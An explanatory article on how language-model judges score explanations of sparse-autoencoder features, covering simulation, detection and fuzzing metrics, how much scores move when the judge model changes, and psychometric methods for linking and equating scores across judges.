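# Keeping automated interpretability scores comparable when the judge model changes

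## How a language model scores explanations of a model's features

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what the parts of another language model respond to. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes long lists of numbers at each one. Nobody knows in advance what those numbers mean. A neuron, a single unit of the network, is hard to label because it often responds to several unrelated patterns, so much recent work labels features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity, usually one learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the activity as a few active features out of many thousands. At every token, a feature has an activation, a number that is zero almost everywhere and positive where the feature responds.

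SAEs can have millions of features, far too many for people to label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 processed passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation, it predicted the neuron's activation at each token of a set of passages. The closer the predictions were to the actual activations, the higher the explanation's score. According to OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

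The explainer is the model that writes the explanation, and the judge is the model that makes the predictions. Many papers call the judge the scorer or the simulator. One model can fill both roles, as GPT-4 did.

Researchers now use average scores to compare whole SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 200 SAEs, and one of its eight measures is an automated interpretability score.

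### One feature through the pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure behind Delphi, an open-source library that *Automating interpretability with agents* calls the current standard for labelling SAE features. A worked example in the judge's prompt, about a feature for positions in American football, illustrates the steps.

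The researchers first run the model over a large body of text, in this case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active. For the football feature, this would turn up passages about tight ends, tackles and guards. Some features never activate on the sample and drop out at this step, including about 15% of those in one SAE with 131,000 features per layer.

The explainer then receives 40 of these passages, each 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens in brackets and their activations listed underneath. For the football feature, the explanation is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position."

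The explanation depends a good deal on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "buffer" and similar words. The explainer described only the concept of a buffer when it saw just the most strongly activating passages, but it also included "buff" and "Buffy" when it saw passages from the whole range of activation. The judge classified 74% of passages correctly with the first explanation and 93% with the second. Since only the explanation changed, this is the kind of difference the scores are meant to measure.

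Finally, the judge receives the explanation and new passages, only some of which activate the feature. It processes the passages five at a time, in shuffled order, and returns a list of ones and zeros. The researchers compare this list with the feature's true activations.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The original method of Bills and colleagues is simulation. The judge predicts a number for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations:

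$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the judge's prediction, a bar marks an average, and the sums cover all tokens from all passages together. The score is 1 if the predictions match the true activations perfectly and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

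Suppose the true activations on three tokens are 0, 1 and 2. A judge that predicts 0, 5 and 10 scores 1, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number doesn't change the correlation. A judge that predicts 0, 1 and 4 gets the order right but scores only 0.96. Two judges can therefore predict different values for every token and get the same simulation score, if one set of predictions is an increasing linear function of the other.

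The choice of passages also affects the score. Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain few activations. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. On such a mixture, a judge can raise its score just by distinguishing the active passages from the rest. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured the size of this effect for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. A predictor given only each passage's average activation reached a mean correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions reached 0.160.

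Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs about $18,700 if the judge predicts one token at a time, compared with about $590 for detection.

Detection gives the judge a simpler task, which is to decide whether a passage activates the feature. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, explained the reasoning in a 2024 post. An explanation works as a classifier, and it can fail by being too broad or too narrow. For a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" would lead a judge to accept too many passages, and "stop after don't" would lead it to miss some.

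In the football example the five passages mention a tight end, months in *The Lord of the Rings*, a defensive end, rules about advertising, and a tackle and a guard. The correct answers in the prompt are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The feature does not respond to the defensive end passage, though a defensive end is a football position too. A judge that takes the explanation at its word might well answer 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Two measures of its success are

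$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{P+N}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P}+\frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of activating and non-activating passages, $TP$ is the number of activating passages the judge accepts, and $TN$ is the number of non-activating passages it rejects. This judge has an accuracy of 4/5, or 0.80. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 2/2 and 2/3, or 0.83.

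Fuzzing applies the same question to individual tokens. Some tokens in each passage are bracketed, and the judge decides whether they fit the explanation. For example, brackets around "tight end" are correct, but brackets around "about" and "men" in a passage on line coaches are wrong. The prompt's five fuzzing examples have the answers 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, so a judge whose only error is accepting one of the two wrong markings has a balanced accuracy of (3/3 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75.

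Fuzzing and detection can give the same explanation very different scores. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that the explainer described as verbs connecting a subject with further information about it, usually in formal or descriptive writing. This explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right verbs once they were marked, but the explanation was too vague for it to tell which sentences would contain a verb that activates the feature. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores.

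### One name, several scales

Papers calculate the "detection score" in different ways. Some use accuracy or balanced accuracy, and others use the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). AUC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen activating passage higher than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting half. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) both report AUC for detection and fuzzing.

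If the judge gives only yes-or-no answers, AUC and balanced accuracy are equal. They can differ when it gives graded confidence. For example, a judge might put the probability of activation at 0.4 and 0.3 for two activating passages, and at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for three non-activating ones. It ranks the passages perfectly, so its AUC is 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, it labels all five non-activating, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A new judge that ranks the passages the same way but gives higher probabilities could have a much higher balanced accuracy with the same AUC.

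Plain accuracy also depends on the mix of passages. The last column of the table shows the score a judge would get by answering "no" to every passage.

| Source | Activating / non-activating passages per feature | Measure | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 50 / 20 | balanced accuracy | 0.50 |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100 / 100 | accuracy | 0.50 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 4 / 10 | accuracy | 0.71 |

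A detection score of 0.75 is therefore a respectable result in the first two set-ups and close to worthless in the third.

### The judge has an answer key to meet

Many uses of language models as judges involve subjective judgment. In interpretability, for example, the 2025 paper *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses GPT-4.1-mini to rate the similarity between a new description of a feature and a reference description from 1 to 5. The prompt includes the advice "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose 5." Another model might apply that advice more generously, and no measurement would show which model's standard for a 5 was correct.

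In simulation, detection and fuzzing, the right answers exist before the judge starts, because anyone can run the model on the passage, pass its activations through the SAE and see where the feature is active. The judge is more like a student taking a test with the explanation as notes than a teacher grading essays. This analogy, which comes from educational testing rather than interpretability research, suggests that a new judge's scores will mostly reflect its ability and how much the explanation helps or hinders it, whereas equally competent essay graders can differ in severity. Habits such as saying yes when in doubt still affect the judge's scores.

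A score measures how useful an explanation is to the particular model judging it. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, human experts wrote explanations with the help of an online feature browser, and these scored 58%, against 84% for Delphi's. The post presents this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how high scores can go. The experts' explanations may also have scored lower because they were written for people. EleutherAI cautions that human explanations do not always aim for high detection and fuzzing scores, and that explanations people find good might need other measures.

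An answer key shows whether the judge was right, but not how it reached its answer. Paulo and colleagues tested this by giving the judge random explanations, which belonged to other features or to nothing in particular. The median detection score was 0.51 with these and 0.74 with real explanations, which is reassuring for detection on their passages. Chen's results on fuzzing are much less reassuring. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, the stored fuzzing tests had 20 activating and 5 non-activating examples, and the non-activating ones had more marked tokens on average (3.6 against 1.9). For 500 features of GPT-2 small, Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the explanation. Given the number of marks in the non-activating examples, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had served as judges. SAEBench shows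 its detection passages without marks, so a judge can't use this shortcut there.

A high score also doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that, in many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models. The explanations were accurate enough, but the features they described were often simple, tied to one or a few tokens.

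### Fourteen answers per feature

For example, SAEBench, a widely used benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, samples 1,000 features from each SAE and tests each explanation on 14 passages: 10 random ones, 2 on which the feature is most active, and 2 drawn with probability proportional to activation. GPT-4o mini is the judge, and the score is its accuracy.

Most features are so rare that the 10 random passages will usually contain no activation. A judge that answers "no" for all 14 passages then gets 10/14, or 0.71, without any explanation. Accuracy can also stay the same when the judge's behaviour changes a lot. Suppose an old judge accepts one of the four activating passages and none of the random ones, while a new judge accepts all four and wrongly accepts three random ones. Both get 11 of 14 right, an accuracy of 0.79, but their balanced accuracies are 0.63 and 0.85.

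For any one feature, 14 answers are very few. If the judge's true rate of correct answers is 0.8 and the answers are independent, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{14}} \approx 0.11$$

so a 95% margin is roughly 0.2 either way. The average over 1,000 features is far steadier, with a standard error from this source of about 0.003. SAEBench can thus give a precise mean for an SAE while saying little about which of its features have good explanations.

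Larger tests do not solve the problem. Van der Ben and colleagues repeatedly drew new activating passages from the same corpus and generated new explanations each time. They estimated that lasting differences between features accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores for one model and 7% for the other. For simulation scores, the estimates were slightly below zero, which means no repeatability. Under either method, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten highest on the next, even though average scores stayed fairly stable across most conditions. Part of this instability comes from the explanations rather than the judge, since both the passages and the explanations changed between draws.

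Judge models do not stay available indefinitely. When Chen wanted to rescore Neuronpedia's features on corrected items, one of the two original judges, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was no longer available, so another model replaced it. EleutherAI had already noticed in 2024 that the size of the judge affects the score even when the explanation is unchanged.

If a research group replaces its judge but keeps every explanation and passage the same, a rise in the mean score cannot come from better explanations. The new judge may follow the explanations more closely, or use its knowledge of the subject to fill in what a vague explanation leaves out. It may also have found a cue in the passages, or it may answer yes more often. If the group scores a new SAE with the new judge at the same time, it cannot separate any real gain in the features from these effects.

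## How much scores move when the judge is replaced

The simplest way to measure the effect of a new judge is to give the old and new judges the same explanations and passages, then compare their scores. In interpretability, most of the direct evidence comes from researchers who ran this check while studying something else. They made small comparisons and reported little beyond medians, means and correlations.

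### Larger and smaller judges

EleutherAI made an early comparison of judges in July 2024, when its usual judge was Llama-3 70B. Detection and fuzzing scores for the same explanations changed with the size of the judge. Scores from judges of different sizes still correlated, and Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores. The team suggested that "one could estimate some calibration curve" if several judges scored more explanations. Such a curve would convert one judge's scores into the units of another. The team published its comparison as plots and did not fit a curve.

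Paulo and colleagues, an overlapping team, later reported scores from three judges for the same explanations. The table shows median scores, with the interquartile range across features in brackets.

| Score | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
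| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

Claude's detection scores are more spread out than Llama 70B's, although the medians are close and Paulo and colleagues describe the two judges' fuzzing and detection scores as similarly distributed. Claude's lower quartile for detection is 0.05 below Llama 70B's and its upper quartile is 0.02 above, so adding a constant to Claude's scores would not make both quartiles match. A group that kept only features with detection scores above 0.85 would keep about a quarter of them with Llama 70B as the judge and more than a quarter with Claude.

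The choice of judge matters more for simulation, which is the harder task. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the judge raised the median simulation score from 0.29 to 0.33, while replacing it as the explainer raised the median only to 0.30. Changing the judge also changed the order of some features. On a set of 100 features, the rank correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38 when Claude did the simulating. Rank correlation depends only on order, so a change of scale alone could not have caused this rise.

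The fuzzing and detection medians and quartiles for Llama 8B as judge are identical to those in another of the paper's tables, where Llama 8B wrote the explanations instead. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree on all six numbers, so one of the rows may be a copying error. Llama 8B's lower scores are still consistent with the paper's claim that smaller judges give lower scores. If the detection figure is right, replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B as judge lowers the score by 0.04, which is as large as the gap Paulo and colleagues found between SAEs with 131,000 and 16,000 features on Gemma 2 9B (0.74 against 0.70).

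### When judges rate concepts

Some measures use the judge's ratings rather than its predictions. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has a judge rate how clearly a passage expresses the concept in a feature's description (0 for absent, 1 for partial, 2 for clear). It drops the partial cases and compares the remaining ratings with the feature's activations. One resulting measure, purity, is high if the strongest activations fall only on passages that express the concept.

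To find out how small a judge they could use, they compared five models with GPT-4o on descriptions of features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. GPT-4o rated the concept absent in 243,233 cases, partial in 24,766 and clear in 19,716. The table shows how often, in per cent, each of the other judges gave the same rating.

| GPT-4o's rating | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o mini |
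|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 63.8 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 93.4 |
| Partial | 22.1 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 44.8 |
| Clear | 20.9 | 70.3 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 79.3 |
| Valid answers | 8.8 | 72.2 | 82.8 | 88.3 | 88.6 |

The last row is apparently the share of answers in a usable format. Llama-3.2-1B mostly failed at that, before any question of judgement arose.

Puri and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models give better evaluations, and that Llama-3.3-70B performs comparably to GPT-4o mini. But these two judges differ from GPT-4o in separate ways. GPT-4o mini gave a lower rating to about a fifth of the passages that GPT-4o called clear. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with GPT-4o on more of those, but it gave a higher rating to 11.3% of the passages that GPT-4o called absent. Because absent cases are so common, this amounts to about 27,000 passages, more than all the cases GPT-4o called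 clear. The effect on scores depends heavily on how many of them received a 2 rather than a 1, since the 1s are excluded.

These ratings can't be checked against activations, so agreement with GPT-4o doesn't establish accuracy. If GPT-4o is too strict about some kind of concept, a more sensible judge would show less agreement in this table. The comparison also covers only the ratings, so it doesn't show how much a feature's purity would change with another judge.

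### Two judges from the same family

A more recent check used two closely related judges. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a training penalty for SAEs and compared it with four existing methods on Gemma-2-2B. For each SAE they sampled 128 features. An explainer described each feature from 15 passages, and GPT-5-mini then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. To see whether the results depended on the judge, they scored all the methods again with GPT-5.

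| Training method | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Change | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2R | 0.9239 | 0.9218 | −0.0021 | 0.94 |
| Batch TopK | 0.9208 | 0.9161 | −0.0047 | 0.89 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9196 | 0.9153 | −0.0043 | 0.81 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9120 | 0.9031 | −0.0089 | 0.89 |
| TopK | 0.8762 | 0.8735 | −0.0027 | 0.94 |

The larger judge gave a lower mean score for all five methods, so a bigger model doesn't always raise scores. The drop is small, between two and nine answers in a thousand, and the methods stay in the same order. But the drop varies by method, so C2R's lead over Batch TopK grew from 0.0031 to 0.0057, and its lead over Matryoshka from 0.0119 to 0.0187. Scores from either judge give little reason to prefer one of the top four methods. When Jin and colleagues retrained those four with five random seeds at one sparsity setting, the mean scores ranged from 0.9297 to 0.9311, with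 margins of 0.005 to 0.012.

Jin and colleagues cite the correlations, 0.81 to 0.94, as confirmation that interpretability rankings are consistent across the judges, but they do not state what the data points are. A correlation of 0.81 needs at least 13 points to reach the significance they report (p < 0.001), so the points are presumably individual features. If so, each correlation shows whether the features of one method that score high with GPT-5-mini also score high with GPT-5. The order of the methods depends on their mean scores, which these correlations do not compare.

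Nor can a correlation reveal a change of scale. Suppose an old judge gives four explanations 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and a new judge gives them 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. The correlation is exactly 1. Yet the mean has risen from 0.75 to 0.775, the spread has halved, and with a cut-off of 0.72 three explanations pass instead of two. The average squared difference between two judges' scores $x$ and $y$ splits into three parts:

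$$\overline{(x-y)^2} = (\bar x-\bar y)^2 + (s_x-s_y)^2 + 2s_xs_y(1-r)$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation. The first part comes from the difference in means and the second from the difference in spread, and $r$ appears only in the third. In the example the third part is zero, but the scores still differ by about 0.06 on a typical explanation (the square root of the average squared difference). Jin and colleagues report their judges' means, which are enough to calculate the first part, but not the standard deviations, so their table would not show a change in spread like the one between Llama 70B and Claude.

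Correlations also depend on how much scores vary across features. In the same paper, three people repeated the whole procedure on 30 features, writing explanations as well as predictions. Two of them matched GPT-5-mini on almost the same share of predictions, 97.8% and 97.6%, but the correlations between their scores and the model's were 0.74 and 0.86. When most scores are close to 1, a few answers can change the correlation substantially.

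### How much scores move under a single judge

Whether a shift of a few hundredths matters depends on how much scores vary for other reasons. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

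- the corpus that supplied the passages (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or GitHub code)
- the random draw of 10 passages from each feature's 100 most activating ones, repeated five times
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases)

For each change they estimated reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

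The numerator is the variance from lasting differences between features. The denominator adds the variance within features, which is how much a feature's score moves when the procedure changes. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good. In the table, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
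|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores were reliable when the explainer or the wording changed, but not when the passages did. This is partly because the test has only 10 activating and 10 non-activating passages, so one answer moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation across features within a single draw. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed. However, the mean fuzzing scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.58, close to chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76. Scores this low leave few real differences between features to reproduce, so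 the unreliability may be due more to this version of the test than to fuzzing in general.

Unlike an ordinary correlation, these ICCs fall when all scores shift together. In the example of the four explanations, the correlation is 1 but the one-way ICC, the form used here for the draws, is 0.82. A low ICC can therefore mean that the features changed order, that the whole scale moved, or both. For simulation, both happened. The top ten features were reshuffled, and the mean score on Pythia-160M ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, with the same judge and explainer. The draws ranked in the same order on Apertus-8B, which suggests that the differences between them were systematic rather than random.

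Simulation scores can vary widely even when the explanation barely changes. For one feature, the explainer gave nearly the same description on all five draws, "algebraic equations and variable assignments". The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

Van der Ben and colleagues then compared these effects with the effect of SAE architecture, using three architectures for each model. On all four scores and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than architecture did. According to their full table, architecture's share was 3% or less in seven of the eight cases. The exception was detection on Apertus-8B, where architecture accounted for 15% and corpus for 46%. (The main text gives 11% and 50% for this case, and the two disagree elsewhere by similar amounts.)

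Comparing the combined effect of four sources with that of architecture alone slightly understates architecture's relative importance. Some of the corpus effect is also legitimate, since a feature for programming syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia. But a score shouldn't depend on which passages happen to be sampled, and that alone had a larger effect than architecture in all eight cases, though only slightly larger for detection on Apertus-8B.

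None of this variation comes from changing the judge, because Gemini Flash scored every explanation. Van der Ben and colleagues name variation between judges as a source of instability that they did not study. A research group therefore can't use their results to predict how far its scores will move when it replaces its judge. The results do show that the group needs to use the same passages when it compares the two judges, because a fresh draw of passages could shift the scores more than the new judge does. Their reporting checklist includes the name and version of the explainer but has no entry for the judge, which seems to be an oversight.

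Which model is the judge may matter here too. Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and judged them. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the reliability of purity on Pythia-160M fell from 0.65 to 0.46, while that of detection hardly changed (0.82 and 0.87). Gemini Flash may score text more consistently when it is in its own style, but the evidence is weak because the confidence intervals for purity overlap.

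### Replacing judges in other tasks

Outside interpretability, researchers have compared judges in tasks such as essay grading, proposal review and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) studied mainly the last of these. It kept the candidate answers fixed and followed two upgrade paths for the judge, one through four Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and the other through four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Accuracy here means agreement with the datasets' labels, which in most cases record human preferences and so are more subjective than a feature's activations.

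The largest gain was between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, where accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, rose from 0.463 to 0.617. But on another dataset, PandaLM, the 32B model scored 0.769, slightly below the 1.7B model's 0.779. Accuracy never differed by more than 0.022 between neighbouring MiniMax releases. Only two of the 18 tests between neighbouring models remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and both compared Qwen3 1.7B with 4B.

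The other 16 replacements were not necessarily harmless. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts the examples that only one of the two judges got right and checks whether one judge has significantly more of them. If each judge is right on 50 examples that the other gets wrong, the test finds no difference, even though 100 verdicts have changed. In a series of interpretability scores, such a replacement could leave the mean unchanged but change which features look well explained.

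The judges' biases changed along with their accuracy. Swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen3-1.7B's verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax models' verdicts in 12% to 15%. Adding harmless padding to an answer swayed the smallest judge at a rate of 0.547, compared with about 0.13 for MiniMax. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge helped little, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. With five votes instead of one, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 0.463 to 0.482.

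Some of the apparent effect of a new judge can come from the software that reads its answers. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate their verdicts, accuracy rose by as much as 0.317. But their program counted any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate. The same problem could arise in detection, where the judge must return a list of ones and zeros. If the software counts an unreadable list as all zeros, a new judge that formats its answers more reliably will accept more passages, even if it is no better at matching passages to explanations.

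## What it takes for two judges' scores to be on the same scale

Testing organisations faced this problem long before language models. In the First World War, the US Army used several forms of its Alpha intelligence test to prevent cheating, and a score had to mean the same thing on every form. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of tests, have since developed standards for when one score can replace another. No published study appears to apply these standards to interpretability scores from different judges, so this section applies them by analogy with educational testing.

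In the analogy, an explained feature is a test taker, and the quality of its explanation is the test taker's ability. A judge, together with its prompt and passages, is one form of the test, so replacing the judge is like giving the same people a different form.

### Predicting, aligning and equating

Linking is the general term for relating the scores of two tests. Holland and Dorans (2006), in *Linking and Equating*, divide linking into predicting, scale aligning and equating. Moses (2025) updates their framework in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*.

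Prediction gives the best guess at the score the old judge would have given. If $x$ is the new judge's score and $y$ the old judge's, with means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$, standard deviations $s_x$ and $s_y$, and correlation $r$, the linear prediction is

$$\hat y = \bar y + r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}(x-\bar x)$$

Alignment instead gives the converted scores the same distribution as the old ones. The linear version matches the mean and standard deviation:

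$$y^{*} = \bar y + \frac{s_y}{s_x}(x-\bar x)$$

Equipercentile alignment matches the two judges' whole score distributions. If 90% of features score below 0.92 with the new judge and 90% score below 0.85 with the old one, then a new score of 0.92 becomes 0.85 on the old judge's scale.

The two formulas differ only by the factor $r$, but the choice matters. Suppose the new judge's scores average 0.80 and the old judge's 0.70, both have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the correlation is 0.8. A feature that scores 0.95 with the new judge gets 0.85 by alignment and 0.82 by prediction. The prediction is closer to the old judge's average because part of any very high score comes from luck or from quirks of the new judge. Prediction is also slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 0.060, compared with 0.063 for alignment.

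However, predicted scores cluster closer to the mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.08. If the scores follow a normal curve, 6.7% of the old judge's scores exceed 0.85 but only 3.0% of the predicted ones do. A group that publishes the share of features above 0.85 would report a fall of more than half, caused entirely by the formula. Reversing the prediction also doesn't recover the original score. Predicting the new judge's score from an old score of 0.82 gives 0.90, not the original 0.95.

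Equating uses the same arithmetic as alignment but involves a much stronger claim, that the converted scores can replace the old ones for any purpose. Whether this is true depends on the tests, and the arithmetic can't show it. As Moses points out, one could align two sets of unrelated random numbers. Their distributions would match, but the converted scores would be useless for predicting anything.

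### The requirements for equating

The *equate Package Vignette*, the guide to a statistical package, summarises the usual five requirements, which it takes from Holland and Dorans:

- Same construct: both tests measure the same thing.
- Equal reliability: both measure it with the same precision.
- Symmetry: converting a score and then converting it back returns the original score.
- Equity: for a test taker of any given ability, it makes no difference which test they take.
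- Population invariance: the conversion is the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data.

Moses traces the list through earlier work, including Kolen and Brennan's textbook on equating, and adds that reliability should be high as well as equal and that testing conditions should match. He describes the requirements as aspirations that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

Symmetry is the easiest requirement to satisfy, since it depends only on using an alignment rather than a regression. A research group can also mostly match the scoring conditions by keeping the same passages, instructions and software for reading the answers, though a setting such as the amount of reasoning before an answer may exist for only one of the models.

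A more accurate judge can have less reliable scores, which makes equal reliability hard to check. Suppose each feature has 20 passages. The old judge is right 70% of the time on average, and its true rate varies across features with a standard deviation of 0.10. The new judge is right 90% of the time on average, but its true rates for most features are close to the maximum, so the standard deviation is 0.05. Sampling error falls from about 0.10 to 0.07, but reliability also falls, from 0.49 to 0.36, because the true rates differ less between features.

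Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, uses short science answers to show that a judge's reliability coefficient depends on the material it scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 answers against ten-point checklists and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. In simulations at the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Two judges' reliabilities are therefore comparable only if both come from the same features and passages, and even then they depend on the material as well as the judges.

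The evidence on population invariance comes mainly from essay grading, and it isn't encouraging. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how severely 11 judges graded two sets of essays, ENEM and ASAP. From one set to the other, severity moved by anything from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the judge. For the two judges at the extremes, a conversion that was right for one set would be wrong by 1.26 standard deviations for the other. Detection has an answer key, which may keep judges closer together than essay grading does. But a new judge that knows more about programming could easily gain more on features for code than on features for common words, and a single conversion would then be wrong for both. (Measures of how far conversions differ between groups exist, and so do statistical tests of whether equally good explanations have the same chance of each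 result under either judge.)

### The case that two judges can't be equated

Equity is the most demanding requirement: an explanation's chance of passing should not depend on which judge scores it. Suppose a feature passes if its explanation scores at least 0.80. Two judges give every explanation the same score on average, but the standard error is 0.10 for the old judge and 0.05 for the new one. An explanation whose long-run average is 0.70 passes 16% of the time with the old judge and 2% of the time with the new one. An explanation that averages 0.90 passes 84% of the time with the old judge and 98% with the new one.

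Equity rules this out because it covers the whole distribution of scores at each level of quality, not only the average. Frederic Lord, who introduced the requirement, proved in 1980 that it can hold only if the scores are perfectly reliable or the two tests are so alike that they need no conversion. The repeated draws by van der Ben and colleagues showed that interpretability scores are far from perfectly reliable.

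Longer tests would reduce that problem, but they would not make the two judges' scores measure the same thing. A detection score reflects how useful an explanation is to one particular judge, so switching to a more capable judge arguably changes what the score measures.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this idea a formal basis. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text in Shannon's classical theory, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They define the usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ as

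$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods available to the reader. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise about $Y$ that any of those methods achieves when given $X$, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same quantity without $X$.

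For detection, let $Y$ be whether the feature activates and $X$ the explanation, and suppose the reader sees the passage both with and without the explanation. Giving the reader more methods can lower both terms, so their difference can move either way. A stronger reader may understand an explanation that a weaker one couldn't use, which makes the explanation worth more, or it may guess from the passage alone, which makes the explanation worth less. Ordinary detection scores don't account for what the reader could guess without the explanation, so both changes look like an improvement. The theory fits imperfectly, because a judge is one fixed model rather than the best method in a set, and a larger judge can score lower, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-5-mini.

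Interpretability research offers some direct evidence that readers differ in this way. Chen gave explanations of 49 features to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of writing text, and to Llama-3.1-8B. Both predicted activations on the same passages, which Chen had cut to remove clues about where the activation was. Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 and Llama 0.194. When Chen shuffled the explanations, the scores fell to 0.013 and 0.019. Both models' scores therefore depended almost entirely on the explanations, but Jev predicted activations from them much better. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the two models gave their predictions.

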